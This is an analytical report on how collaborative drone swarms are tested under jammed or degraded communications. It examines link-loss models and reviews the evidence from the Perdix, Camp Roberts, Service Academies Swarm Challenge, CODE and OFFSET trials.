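# Testing Collaborative Drone Autonomy in Communication-Denied Environments

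## How lost links change what a drone team can do

Collaborative autonomy is software that lets several vehicles share information, divide tasks and adjust plans among themselves without step-by-step human control. Armed forces want it for teams of drones largely because radio links are unreliable in war. An opponent can drown out a signal with noise (jamming) or imitate it (spoofing). Hills and buildings also block signals, and distance weakens them. The defense analyst Andrew Metrick advised the US military at a conference panel to assume that "in places, our communications are going to break and fail" (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). Engineers call conditions communication-denied when the links to people, between vehicles, or both are unusable, and degraded when the links work only partly.

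Ordinary military drones cope badly with either condition. *CODE*, a program summary from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, describes most unmanned aircraft as needing continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by analysts. A team that keeps working without those people is harder to build and to test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) identifies the lack of continuous human control as a key challenge, and notes that responsibility for safety shifts from the user toward the designer, developer and tester. Testers therefore have to be exact about which link failed and how.

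### What each lost link takes away

Without the link to the human, nobody can steer the team, approve an action, pass on new intelligence or call off the mission. The drones may still communicate well with one another, but they have to work from the goals and limits they had when contact ended, and from the commander's intent, meaning the purpose and desired result of the mission. *The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) defines autonomy as requiring a system, at some point, to devise and carry out a course of action that satisfies the commander's intent without human support.

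The links between vehicles carry updates to each drone's world model, which is its stored picture of targets, teammates, finished tasks and its own position. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, identify two problems that arise when these updates stop. Drones are less able to keep a safe distance from each other, because avoiding a neighbor requires knowing its current position and motion. They also search less efficiently, because they go back over ground that teammates have already covered.

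In the simulator that Lott and Honary (2026) built for *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, a robot removes a target from its list when it reaches the target or receives a message that a teammate is there. If that message is lost, the target stays on the list and a second robot makes a wasted visit.

When a drone loses satellite navigation, its radios still work. It falls back on inertial navigation, which estimates position by adding up the drone's measured movements, so small errors accumulate. Scheidt and colleagues note that this growing position error harms coordination with the other vehicles. The drone also reports its wrong position to teammates, which can do more damage than sending nothing. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) simulated four agents that merge their detections into one picture. When 40% of the observations were corrupted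 with false detections and wrong positions, the team's F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) fell from 95.8 to about 14. Agents that exchanged nothing stayed at 95.8. The test somewhat favored those agents, since each could already see its own quarter of the scene reliably and messages had nothing to add. Still, the result shows why a trial should disable navigation and radio separately before disabling them together, so that testers can tell which loss caused a problem.

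### Who holds the plan

How much a drone team can still do after losing its links depends on where the planning happens. With a central planner, one computer gathers information from the whole team, assigns the tasks and sends each drone its part. Given complete information, this can produce the best overall plan, but as Lott and Honary point out, it concentrates communication, computation and decision authority at a single node. With decentralized planning, every drone runs the planning software itself, using its own observations and whatever messages arrive. No single loss stops the team, but drones with different information may reach different answers, so that two of them claim the same task or none does.

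The navigation task in *AgentComm-Bench* gives a rough idea of how much a centrally directed team can lose when its links fail. A coordinator sends each of four agents its waypoints by message. The agents reached 96.7% of the waypoints with perfect links, but only 3.6% with no messages, when they wandered at random. Much of the drop comes from the set-up, because the agents did not store a copy of their route, which a sensible real design would do. In a search task, where an agent can still come across targets on its own, losing all messages only cut the share of targets found from 26.8% to 20.7%.

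*Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, describes several arrangements between the two extremes. One of the drones can act as the central planner, with a rule for replacing it if it is destroyed, such as handing control to the drone with the lowest tail number. In a hierarchy, several squad leaders each direct a few drones, which makes the team less vulnerable to disrupted communications, although orders take longer to pass down as the group grows. A commander can also broadcast one order to all the drones and let each work out how to carry it out, which removes the single point of failure and makes specific actions harder to predict. Succession rules are particularly suspect in a denied environment because, if the team splits in two, both halves can follow the rule correctly and the half without the leader may still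 promote a new one while the old one is flying.

The size of a drone formation is weak evidence of which of these arrangements it uses, or whether it uses any. An external computer commanded all 1,218 drones in Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call this kind of behavior collective but not collaborative, and they warn that an observer who does not know the algorithms may struggle to tell the difference. One way to tell is to remove some of the drones and see whether the rest replan to fill the gaps, because a choreographed formation will keep flying with holes in it.

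*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes a simulation in which drones with no coordinator claimed places in a picture. Old claims faded, so the places of destroyed drones became free within a bounded time. In the hardest setting, the drones formed the picture in 95% of 240 simulation runs, and they repaired it after half the swarm vanished without warning. Planning methods that kept old claims indefinitely did far worse. But letting claims fade can cause problems when radios fail, because the other drones can't tell whether a silent drone has crashed and may take over work that it is still doing.

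Drones can continue to coordinate after losing their communication links. Karakasis and Saad trained simulated drones to predict, from memory, the messages they would have received from their neighbors. The drones use these predictions to make decisions during an outage but never add them to their maps, so the maps contain only what the team has observed. In simulation, the team performed nearly as well as a fully connected one. A trial should therefore measure what a team does without its links rather than infer it from the state of the network.

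### How links degrade

"Degraded" covers several patterns of failure, and software that handles one may fail under another.

The simplest pattern is independent loss, or Bernoulli loss, in which every message has the same chance of being lost, whatever happened to the one before. Lott and Honary apply that chance separately to each receiver, so one broadcast can reach two teammates and miss a third. Even this mild loss leaves teammates with different world models.

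Real interference tends to come in stretches, and the Gilbert-Elliott model imitates this with a link that switches between a "good" and a "bad" state. The switching depends on the probability that a good link stays good until the next message and the probability that a bad link stays bad. In Lott and Honary's version, the bad state loses every message. In Bansal and Gangwani's version, the bad state loses 95% of messages and the good state loses 2%.

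Loss also grows with distance. Radio power falls as it spreads, and on top of that the received strength flickers from moment to moment as copies of the signal arrive by different paths, an effect called fading. Lott and Honary compute the received power, in decibel units, as

received power = transmitted power − path loss(distance) + random fading

and deliver the message if the result clears a threshold. Their path loss is such that doubling the distance cuts the power to an eighth. At one of their settings, with the threshold at −50.66 dBm (decibels relative to a milliwatt), the formula delivers about 92% of messages at 10 meters and about 50% at 20. Their grid is tiny compared with a real operating area, but the steepness carries over to larger scales with stronger radios. They use Rayleigh fading, which suits links with no dominant direct path. Karakasis and Saad use Rician fading, which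 assumes a strong line of sight and so fits drones high above the ground better.

When message loss depends on distance, a drone team's own movements affect how well it can communicate. Karakasis and Saad observe that drones on a reconnaissance task naturally spread out to cover the ground, and that spreading out weakens their links. Covering more ground therefore conflicts with staying in contact. A test that discards a fixed share of messages regardless of the drones' positions removes this conflict.

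A link can lose no packets and still have serious delays. In flight tests reported in *AQUILA* (2025), a fixed-wing drone on a cellular link had 0% packet loss at every altitude tested, up to 500 meters, but the delay fluctuated. Counting only lost messages would have missed this problem. *Multi-Connectivity for UAVs* (2026) reports data rates that swung between almost nothing and about 35 megabits a second as a mesh link, one relayed between aircraft, dropped out and returned. The receiver had to release data in its original order, so it held newer packets until the late ones arrived and then released them all together.

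When messages arrive late, software that treats the newest one as current will act on old positions. In Bansal and Gangwani's navigation task, a fixed delay of half a second cut completed waypoints from 96.7% to 65.8%, because agents headed for waypoints that the coordinator had already replaced. That delay spanned 10 to 15 decisions based on old information, but it might span only one for a slower vehicle.

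In a partition, the team splits into groups that can talk within themselves but not to each other. This is the most severe pattern short of total silence. A drone can overcome independent loss by repeating a message until it gets through, but repeating it won't get it across a partition. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies partition in simulated rescue drones with a radio range of 250 meters and calls the separated groups "information islands". Drones on different islands may head for the same distant, valuable task, while an urgent one goes unanswered because each group's information is out of date.

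Well-known methods for dividing up tasks tolerate intermittent connectivity, meaning links that come and go during a mission. However, their guarantees hold only if the links that appear within some bounded time together connect all members of the team. A team that stays split for longer can reconnect by flying back into range, but it must weigh this against the time lost for tasks with deadlines.

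### Why the average loss rate is not enough

Suppose the drones in a trial lose 25% of their messages. If each loss is independent of the others, a gap (a run of lost messages) continues with probability 0.25 after each lost message, so its average length is 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33 messages.

Lott and Honary tested 25% independent loss alongside a Gilbert-Elliott link that stays good with probability 0.95 and stays bad with probability 0.85. The link turns bad with probability 0.05 and recovers with probability 0.15, so it spends 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15) of its time in the bad state, which is again 25%. The average gap, however, is 1/(1 − 0.85), or 6.7 messages.

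| | Independent loss | Burst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 25% | 25% |
| Gaps per 1,000 messages | about 188 | about 38 |
| Average gap | 1.33 messages | 6.7 messages |
| Gaps of 5 or more messages | 0.4% of gaps | 52% of gaps |
| Gaps of 10 or more messages | about 1 gap in 262,000 | 23% of gaps |

If a drone flies at 20 meters a second and reports its position every second, it travels about 47 meters between the reports on either side of an average gap under independent loss, and about 153 meters under burst loss. A separation rule with a 100-meter margin would usually hold in a trial with independent loss and often fail in one with burst loss, even though both trials would be recorded as having 25% loss.

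The pattern of losses can also change how well a design appears to work. Bansal and Gangwani tested a method that sends every message twice. At 40% independent loss, both copies disappear only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the agents completed 86.1% of their waypoints. When the losses came in bursts, with the same 40% average, completion dropped to 68.3% because a burst usually blocked both copies. Agents that sent each message once completed 55.0% under independent loss and 58.3% under bursts, a difference too small to mean much over 30 runs. Bursts therefore cut the advantage of duplication from 31.1 percentage points to 10. A trial that used only independent loss would have overstated the benefit. Testers can avoid this by publishing the distribution of gap lengths alongside the average loss.

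### What a trial has to find out

Creating these conditions with only real aircraft is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so testers mix real and simulated participants. The usual definitions, such as those in Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)*, classify participants by whether the people and the equipment are real. Drones carry no crew, so in these trials the autonomy software takes the place of the people. A live participant is a real aircraft in flight. A virtual participant is a simulated aircraft that runs the real autonomy software. A constructive participant, such as a jammer or a target, is entirely simulated. The system under test includes the autonomy software and its vehicles but not the equipment that runs the trial.

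Testers have to cut or weaken the links in a known way and then watch what the team does. They check whether the drones still divide the work so that no task goes undone and few get done twice, and whether they stay close enough to exchange messages but far enough apart to avoid collisions. After a split, they check whether the groups resolve their conflicting records and get back to work or keep swapping tasks. They also check whether the team stays within the orders and limits it had when contact ended, even when the situation has changed, and whether it does anything its designers neither intended nor expected.

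## Early large-swarm flights, from Perdix to the service academies

Between 2015 and 2017, the US military made several widely publicized flights with teams of dozens of small drones. Each flight's value as evidence depends on whether it was a demonstration or a test.

A demonstration shows that something can happen at least once, under conditions that the organizers choose and in which they usually expect to succeed. A test is meant to find out whether something works, so the testers decide before the flight what they will measure and what would count as failure, and they report the failures along with the successes. One flight can test the aircraft while only demonstrating the group behavior, which is roughly what happened with Perdix.

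### Perdix at China Lake

Perdix is a 290-gram drone with a 30-centimeter wingspan. MIT engineering students designed the original, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use. In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters ejected 103 Perdix drones from their flare dispensers over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense (2017) said in a press release that the swarm had shown collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying and self-healing, which usually means rearranging the group after members drop out.

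The department used "test" and "demonstration" interchangeably. "Test" is fair for the hardware, because the drones had to survive large shocks and ejection at 0.6 times the speed of sound at −10 °C, and any of the 103 could have broken. The department announced that the flight had confirmed the design's reliability, but it did not say how many drones failed. Even the number in the air is slightly uncertain, because a team member counts 104 in *Military Drones*, a CBS 60 Minutes report. A survival count would have helped testers estimate the failure rate. If all 103 had survived, and each ejection was independent of the others, they could have said with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 3%.

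Although the flight used 103 drones, it tested their group behavior only once, because the drones react to one another and made one joint decision. A single test can show that the behavior is possible but not how often it works. CBS News' *Capturing the swarm* describes the flight as a "one-time event" in which the drones performed a complicated maneuver for the first time.

The public video shows the drones circling a point and flying in a crescent, according to The Engineer's *US deploys biggest ever micro-drone swarm*. As with Intel's light show, viewers can't tell from the formations alone whether the drones were collaborating. But the developers told CBS that when they instructed a group of eight drones to fly down a road, the drones divided the job among themselves by radioing their positions and intentions many times a second.

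Testers could have measured all three behaviors the department named. For collective decision-making, they could have recorded which drone took on which part of the job and how long the group took to agree. For formation flying, they could have compared each drone's position with its intended one, before and after a disturbance. For self-healing, they could have removed a known number of drones and timed how long the others took to fill the gaps. The department published none of these figures. It also didn't report how many drones were lost in flight, what share of messages arrived, what the threshold for success was or how many times the tests were repeated.

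CBS reported that William Roper, who directed the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, was confident that Perdix had passed its "final exam", although large amounts of data still had to be analyzed. Nobody announced a numerical pass mark. The military news site The War Zone criticized the coverage at the time, likening it to advertising in an article titled *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon*.

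Perdix had a longer record than this one flight. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, F-16s first dropped the drones in 2014, and 90 Perdix missions followed in an Alaskan exercise in 2015, including a swarm of 20. The office had flown more than 670 by the time it wrote the fact sheet, which gives no results for these flights.

### Lost drones and lost links

The Strategic Capabilities Office says the swarm is resilient because every Perdix communicates and collaborates with every other, so the group has no leader to lose and adapts when its numbers change. The office is describing how the swarm tolerates the loss of drones, and it assumes that the communication links between them work.

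A swarm of 103 drones contains 103 × 102 / 2 = 5,253 pairs. If one drone crashes, the other 102 can still all reach one another. They all detect the lost signal, update their count to 102 and shift to fill the gap.

Now suppose that all 103 drones keep flying but jamming splits them into groups of 52 and 51. The split cuts communication between 52 × 51 = 2,652 pairs of drones, about half the total. Each group stops receiving signals from about half the swarm. If its software responds in the same way that worked well for the crash, the group spreads out to cover the whole area, and the two groups duplicate each other's work. Drones may also fly into space that their software wrongly treats as empty.

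A trial can use two kinds of run to test whether a swarm tolerates losing drones and whether it tolerates losing contact with drones that are still flying. In one, the testers land some of the drones. In the other, they keep the same drones flying but silence their radios. A swarm that handles only the first kind has shown only that it tolerates losing drones.

None of the public accounts of China Lake describes anyone cutting or jamming a link. People on the ground still chose the tasks by calling what the Strategic Capabilities Office terms "plays", such as watching a field. The drones could decide how to carry out a play but could not change it. 60 Minutes put the patrol area at three square miles. A square that size is only about 4 kilometers from corner to corner, so distance would have strained the radios less than on a long mission.

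The flight therefore established that fighters can release more than 100 small drones and that the drones can then gather and fly as a group, but it provides no evidence about how they perform when communication is denied. The swarm was about twice the size of the largest earlier one, since another part of the Navy had flown 50 aircraft together 14 months before. A Navy test engineer overstated the difference in NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake*, saying the swarm was more than three times the size of any known air-launched or ground-launched event.

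### Fifty aircraft over Camp Roberts

The Naval Postgraduate School, a Navy university in Monterey, California, conducted that earlier flight. The U.S. Navy's *ARSENL Reaches Its Ultimate Goal of 50 Autonomous UAVs in Flight* (2015) dates it to August 27, 2015, five weeks after the school's laboratory set its previous record of 30. The school flew half as many aircraft as the Perdix team but published far more about them.

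*Live-Fly, Large-Scale Field Experimentation for Large Numbers of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (Chung, Clement and colleagues, 2016) describes foam aircraft that weighed 2.5 kilograms and could fly for about 50 minutes. The first aircraft launched would be draining their batteries while the last were still on the ground, so the team calculated that it could allow 30 to 45 seconds between launches. It averaged 33.5 seconds, finished launching in just over 28 minutes, and kept 50 aircraft aloft together for about 9 minutes and 45 seconds. It had prepared 68 aircraft, expecting to need four for every three that flew, and it launched 51 because one behaved abnormally and had to come down under manual control.

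One team member directed the swarm's behavior and another monitored the health of the aircraft. With conventional control stations, the team had not managed more than five or six aircraft at once.

Its network measurements are the most relevant to lost links. Each aircraft broadcast its position over Wi-Fi ten times a second and recorded how many of these messages it received from each of the others. On the ground before launch, most pairs exchanged six to ten messages a second. With 15 aircraft flying, messages still passed reasonably well among those in the air and among those on the ground, but poorly between the two groups. With 25 flying, almost no messages passed between air and ground. When all 50 were flying, they formed two groups of 25 in separate areas, and links were weaker between the groups than within them.

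So the swarm's network nearly split into separate groups during launch, even though nobody was jamming it. A network-wide average would have hidden this because the links within each group were working. Chung and colleagues point out that a planner who wants aircraft to coordinate during takeoff would need to know about the near-split.

The aircraft did fairly simple things together. In the main behavior, each one picked the highest aircraft in its stored picture of the group as leader and followed the position that the leader reported. Aircraft that have missed different updates may therefore follow different leaders. The team also measured how well 20 aircraft kept formation, using mean position error, the average distance between where each aircraft should be and where it is. The flight had produced data on both this error and the message rates, but the team did not compare them, which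 would have shown how much worse the formation became as messages went missing.

The flight showed that two operators with a ground crew can direct 50 aircraft from launch to landing, and it provided measurements of how a large airborne network degrades even without enemy interference. It did not test denied communication. The behaviors needed little negotiation, and each aircraft carried two additional radios for debugging and emergency control. The next year, the same group tested two methods for getting the same information to every member of a swarm over unreliable links, in simulation and in live flight (Davis, Chung and colleagues, 2016, *Consensus-based data sharing for large-scale aerial swarm coordination in lossy communications environments*).

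### Swarm against swarm

In both of these flights, the swarm faced no opponent in the air. A contest adds one whose moves the organizers have not scripted, so each swarm has to keep revising its plan. If both sides have the same equipment, the result also provides some evidence about their tactics, which a lone swarm flying a planned route can't provide.

The Naval Postgraduate School and the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) held such a contest at Camp Roberts in February 2017, with ten aircraft on each side. Every aircraft received a three-dimensional picture of the battle over a Wi-Fi network. The school reported that its team won one match, tied one and lost one. Defense Daily, citing a Navy official, reported that an arbitrator had ruled on the simulated kills and that the school had won. Without a published scoring rule, outsiders can't reconcile the two accounts.

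The Service Academies Swarm Challenge, held at the same site that April, had clearer rules. DARPA invited student teams from the Army, Navy and Air Force academies and gave them all the hardware and much of the software. Each team received 20 fixed-wing aircraft and 20 quadrotors, and could field up to 25 at once in each of two 30-minute rounds. The teams fought inside a cube of airspace 500 meters on a side. A team scored by hitting an opposing aircraft with a simulated weapon, by landing an aircraft on the other side's inflatable flag, and by launching quickly and staying aloft.

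The results below come from DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017).

| Match | Score | Aircraft | Simulated hits | Flag landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force v. Army | 58–30 | 20 v. 20 | 13 v. 6 | 0 v. 1 |
| Navy v. Army | 70–37 | 20 v. 25 | 16 v. 8 | 5 v. 3 |
| Navy v. Air Force | 86–81 | 30 v. 30, with 5 of each in reserve | 19 v. 18 | 6 v. 4 |

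Navy beat Army with five fewer aircraft, so numbers alone did not decide that match. Only one of its 24 simulated hits came from a quadrotor. Flying against an opponent exposed that half of the mix was nearly useless in air combat, which a display of the same fleet could easily have hidden.

The scores are a poor measure of collaborative autonomy, however. Launching earned points, and DARPA attributed Air Force's win over Army to how quickly Air Force built up a larger swarm, which depends on the ground crew as well as the software. Each pair of teams met in only one match, so a five-point margin in the final is weak evidence of which team was better. A contest score is also relative, so one swarm can beat another even when both fall short of what a real mission needs.

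Even the simulated hits do not necessarily reflect teamwork. GTRI's *Swarm vs. Swarm* (2017) describes one tactic used in the Challenge, called Greedy Shooter, in which each aircraft attacks the nearest enemy without consulting its teammates, so several may chase the same target. It still succeeded about half the time in GTRI's simulations, and GTRI engineer Kevin DeMarco warned that many agents running simple algorithms can make a swarm look more intelligent than it is. A contest designed to measure collaboration would therefore include a team running Greedy Shooter and measure how much better the negotiating teams perform, since lost messages could reduce that advantage.

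DARPA reported that the 60 aircraft in the final pushed the radio network to its limits and made it harder for both teams to send commands and update their tactics. Congestion is a more likely cause than distance, since two aircraft inside the cube could be at most 866 meters apart. In the 2015 flight, each aircraft broadcast ten position reports and two status messages a second. At those rates, 60 aircraft would send 720 messages a second. The final shows that a swarm can degrade its own links by growing, but DARPA did not publish delays or loss rates that would show how well the tactics worked under those conditions.

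GTRI noted that, in another departure from combat, every vehicle in the Challenge had information about all the others. The weapons and sensors were simulated, so an aircraft probably learned its enemies' positions from the network instead of detecting them. If so, the network was both test equipment and part of the system under test. Jamming it would then have disabled the simulated sensors too, and the testers could not have distinguished a failure of teamwork from a failure of their own equipment. A contest meant to study lost links needs a separate channel for the simulated weapons and sensors.

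The Challenge was a considerable achievement in launching and flying aircraft. No team had flown more than four at once before the event, and each side had 20 up on the first day. It also showed that students could build and revise swarm tactics within a school year. *Zero to Swarm* (Brick, Lanham and colleagues, 2018) describes a series of virtual scrimmages beforehand. The Challenge did not test denied communication, because the rules offered no points for attacking the other side's links and the only disruption was accidental.

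Three matches could not show how different numbers of drones, weapons or radios would change the result, so later researchers turned to simulation. Redder's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Trade-off Analysis of Large-Scale Swarm Engagements*, simulated the targeting algorithms used in the Challenge to check the event's qualitative findings. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, by Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026), varied the size of the swarm, the range of its sensors and radios, and the rate at which it lost members.

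One of Clark and colleagues' scenarios combines the loss of drones with the loss of communication links, which the Perdix publicity conflated. A group of agents searches an area while some are destroyed at random, and the score counts only the areas whose data reaches base. A destroyed agent's data is lost unless the agent has already passed it to a neighbor, which can still bring it back. Clark and colleagues found that communication changed the form of the relationship between swarm size and performance, but they left validation on real hardware to later work. If the effect holds in flight, a swarm's tolerance of lost drones depends partly on its links, so a trial needs some runs in which the swarm loses both drones and links.

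## What the CODE and OFFSET trials tested and reported

Unlike in the flights described so far, where the radios either worked or failed by accident, testers in DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program deliberately cut communications. Another DARPA program, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), ran at about the same time but aimed to send as many as 250 air and ground robots into a city under one person's command. CODE ended in 2019 with six real aircraft in the air and very few published numbers. By the time OFFSET ended in 2021, it had used hundreds of robots and produced several long technical papers, but its communication problems came from buildings and crowded radio channels rather than planned tests.

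### CODE at China Lake and Yuma

DARPA intended CODE as a low-cost upgrade for drones the military already owned. A group of them would fly to a distant area, find moving targets on land or at sea, and attack them under set rules of engagement. One person would supervise the whole group.

In the program's second phase, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon led rival teams. Both flew the RQ-23 Tigershark, a fixed-wing drone, at China Lake, with added hardware and software that could control each aircraft's heading, altitude, speed and sensors. In January 2018, DARPA announced in *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the flights had exceeded their objectives, which were to get the software architecture and test equipment working. The program manager, Jean-Charles Ledé, claimed only "promising progress" on collaboration itself. DARPA then picked Raytheon to finish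 the software. It did not announce how many aircraft or flights each team had, or how the two compared, so outsiders can't tell whether Raytheon's drones cooperated better.

The harder tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground, an Army range in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six live aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave the team its objectives and supervised it at first. The drones then had to find targets behind simulated air defenses and carry out mock attacks on them. Scott Wierzbanowski, by then the program manager, said that the tests included scenarios without communications or GPS "for extended periods". Some targets were planned from the start, and others appeared during the mission. The targets that appeared during the mission are a better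 test of autonomy, because a drone that has lost contact can handle planned targets by just following its last instructions.

In February 2019, the program held its final demonstration at Yuma. Six Tigersharks took off, and the ground team tracked them on a map along with up to 14 virtual aircraft. DARPA (2019) reported four runs, in which testers switched on simulated targets, threats and countermeasures through the White Force Network, a test system from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. According to DARPA, the drones carried out their mission objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

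Four runs are a small sample, and DARPA released no scores for them. It did not say how many targets the drones found, missed or attacked twice, how long the outages lasted, or what would have counted as failure. The public therefore has to rely on DARPA, which funded CODE, for the claim that it succeeded.

DARPA also left unclear which links the testers cut. It described the drones in the 2018 tests as sharing information and making decisions together "with minimal communication", which suggests they could still exchange short messages with one another after losing contact with their commander. A planner who wants to cite CODE as a precedent needs to know whether the testers also cut the links between drones, because working together without those links would have been much harder.

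DARPA's announcements report no test comparing CODE with the earlier software, which sent a drone back to its last programmed mission when it lost contact with its operator. The testers could have flown each scenario once with each version and counted the targets each dealt with. Targets that appeared during the outage would have shown the difference, because the earlier software couldn't respond to them.

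The Tigersharks were also stand-ins for the aircraft DARPA planned to use. DARPA put their speed and performance at about a tenth of those of the planned aircraft, and the testers scaled the simulated threats to match. Radio links are harder to scale. If the testers shrank a 200-kilometer mission to 20 kilometers, drones on opposite sides of the area would be ten times closer together, and in open air their signals would be 100 times stronger. Unless the testers weakened the real radios to compensate, the live aircraft would have stayed in touch more easily than on the full-size mission.

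DARPA planned to hand CODE to Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) when the program closed in 2019. The government owned the software, and NAVAIR had already built a repository of the algorithms. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at NAVAIR's aircraft division, said other services could have both the software and an environment for developing it further. Ledé, by then an adviser to the Air Force Research Laboratory, said the software would move easily to other aircraft or even to ground vehicles. The planned handover suggests the Navy thought CODE was worth keeping. But anyone who installs it on a faster aircraft with different radios would need to repeat the Yuma tests, and would find few published figures for comparison.

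### OFFSET's field experiments

OFFSET began in 2017 under Timothy Chung, who had earlier led the 50-aircraft flight at Camp Roberts. DARPA wanted to give a small infantry unit a swarm that could help it capture part of a city. Chung (2021) described the program's increasingly large missions in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, a briefing for a Navy audience. The first was to isolate an objective within two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes, using about 50 vehicles. The second was a raid with 100 vehicles, and the third was an attempt to seize eight blocks in four to six hours with 250 vehicles.

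DARPA hired two companies to build complete swarms. Northrop Grumman built the Rapid Integration Swarming Ecosystem (RISE), and Raytheon BBN built Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics (CCAST). Smaller firms and universities contributed individual features in 35 short projects. In both swarms, the operator normally picked a tactic instead of steering vehicles. For example, CCAST's tactic for inspecting a building used four drones to look at the sides and one to look at the roof.

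The table combines Chung's schedule with the record in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built RISE. They date FX-4 to June 2020 rather than August.

| Experiment | Date | Place | What the RISE team was trying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-0 | March 2018 | New York Fire Department training site | Robot software, indoors |
| FX-1 | October 2018 | Camp Roberts, California | Control of several robots from one interface |
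| FX-2 | June 2019 | Fort Benning, Georgia | Scouting, with control by tablet and virtual reality |
| FX-3 | December 2019 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Large-scale networking |
| FX-4 | August 2020 | Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington | Improved tactics and augmented-reality control |
| FX-5 | Planned for January 2021 | Camp Shelby, Mississippi | Nothing, because COVID-19 led to its cancellation |
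| FX-6 | November 2021 | Fort Campbell, Tennessee | The full-scale swarm, with real and simulated vehicles |

The later experiments took place in mock towns that the Army uses for training. Printed markers similar to barcodes, which a camera can read, stood for hostile fighters, bombs, medics and intelligence. Some had short-range transmitters that disabled any robot that came too close. The organizers put out 1,901 different markers for FX-6, up from 811 for FX-4. The Navy center that ran the scenario logged the detections with its own software, so the search results do not depend only on the contractors' records.

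### How the two swarms stayed in contact

Raytheon BBN's swarm depended on line of sight to an LTE base station and on a central dispatcher. Each vehicle carried an LTE modem like those in mobile phones. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that the vehicles sent their positions through the base station to the dispatcher, a program that relayed them to the other vehicles and the commander's display. When the commander ordered a tactic without naming vehicles, the dispatcher gave it to the nearest free ones with the right equipment. Each vehicle then planned its own path on board.

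Two drones flying side by side could therefore learn each other's positions only if both could reach the base station. Taranta and colleagues note that this increased the risk of collisions. A drone that lost contact with the station behind a building still had its path planner, but it could not report what it saw or receive a new task. The building-inspection tactic made such losses likely. At Fort Campbell, drones flew at a height of 25 to 50 meters, then descended to within a few meters of the ground to inspect walls, where other buildings could block the signal. A drone with a low battery also relied on the dispatcher to find its replacement.

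Northrop Grumman started with ordinary Wi-Fi and fixed access points, but concrete buildings left large dead zones. The company also decided that nobody could realistically survey a site and install access points before a battle. It switched to a mesh network, so that a robot behind a building could stay connected by relaying through a nearby robot.

The mesh radios shared the same channels, and the team's standard messaging software produced so much traffic that the network became practically unusable with more than a few tens of vehicles. Congestion had also been a problem in the Service Academies Swarm Challenge, where 60 aircraft shared one network.

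The team wrote its own replacement, which let a vehicle broadcast a message once instead of sending separate copies to 200 or more recipients. To save airtime, it sent routine messages without guaranteeing delivery. Important messages carried sequence numbers, so a receiver that noticed a gap could request the missing one. Resending messages can repair scattered losses, but it can't help a vehicle that is completely out of contact.

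RISE still planned centrally, although its radios no longer depended on a central point. When the operator chose a tactic, a program called PyC2 divided it into jobs and announced them. Each vehicle replied with a bid based on its distance from the job, its battery and its condition, and PyC2 picked the winners. Taranta and colleagues chose this arrangement because it gave the operator tighter control and used less radio traffic than letting the vehicles negotiate with each other. They acknowledge that nobody can command the swarm if PyC2 fails or loses contact with the vehicles, and they planned to run PyC2 on the vehicles.

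Two of the smaller projects dealt more directly with lost links. At Fort Benning, Heron Systems replaced RISE's central bidding with an auction among the vehicles, so a robot that could not reach the command software could still take on a task if it could reach another robot. At Camp Shelby, SoarTech's software for searching large buildings stationed some ground robots as relays to carry messages out. Taranta and colleagues report that both worked, but do not say how many tasks the robots completed in and out of contact.

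OFFSET encountered poor communication links in city terrain, but its designers did not build it around total denial. At Fort Campbell, the Northrop Grumman team tested its communications before each mission and fixed any network faults before starting. That is sensible when the aim is to show how many robots one person can command. In a trial of denied communications, the team would also start with a working network but then disable it at a planned moment.

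### The final experiment at Fort Campbell

DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the two swarms together operated more than 300 vehicles. The teams' own papers show that such totals depend on whether one counts the vehicles brought, set out or used. Northrop Grumman brought 274 vehicles, and by the end of the event it had 174 of them working at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Raytheon BBN had hoped for at least 250 but had 183. In the one shift that Brown and Adams analyze in detail, on November 16, its team set out 91 vehicles and used 74. Neither team had 250 real vehicles operating together. Taranta and colleagues attribute RISE's shortfall to logistics.

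Northrop Grumman's strongest results are in searching. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm detected about 600 markers in the first 20 minutes. The team also kept operating for the full three and a half hours allowed for each run, repairing and replacing vehicles as it went.

The scenario required the swarm to scout the town, then isolate the main targets, raid buildings and hold ground. Northrop Grumman took part mainly in the scouting, because its ground robots could not judge their own position or sense their surroundings precisely enough to drive through doorways on their own. Poor positioning and navigation caused most of its failed tasks, which other robots then had to take over. Chung said after the experiment that OFFSET's capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability for future operations". Northrop Grumman's results support his claim much better for scouting than for raids.

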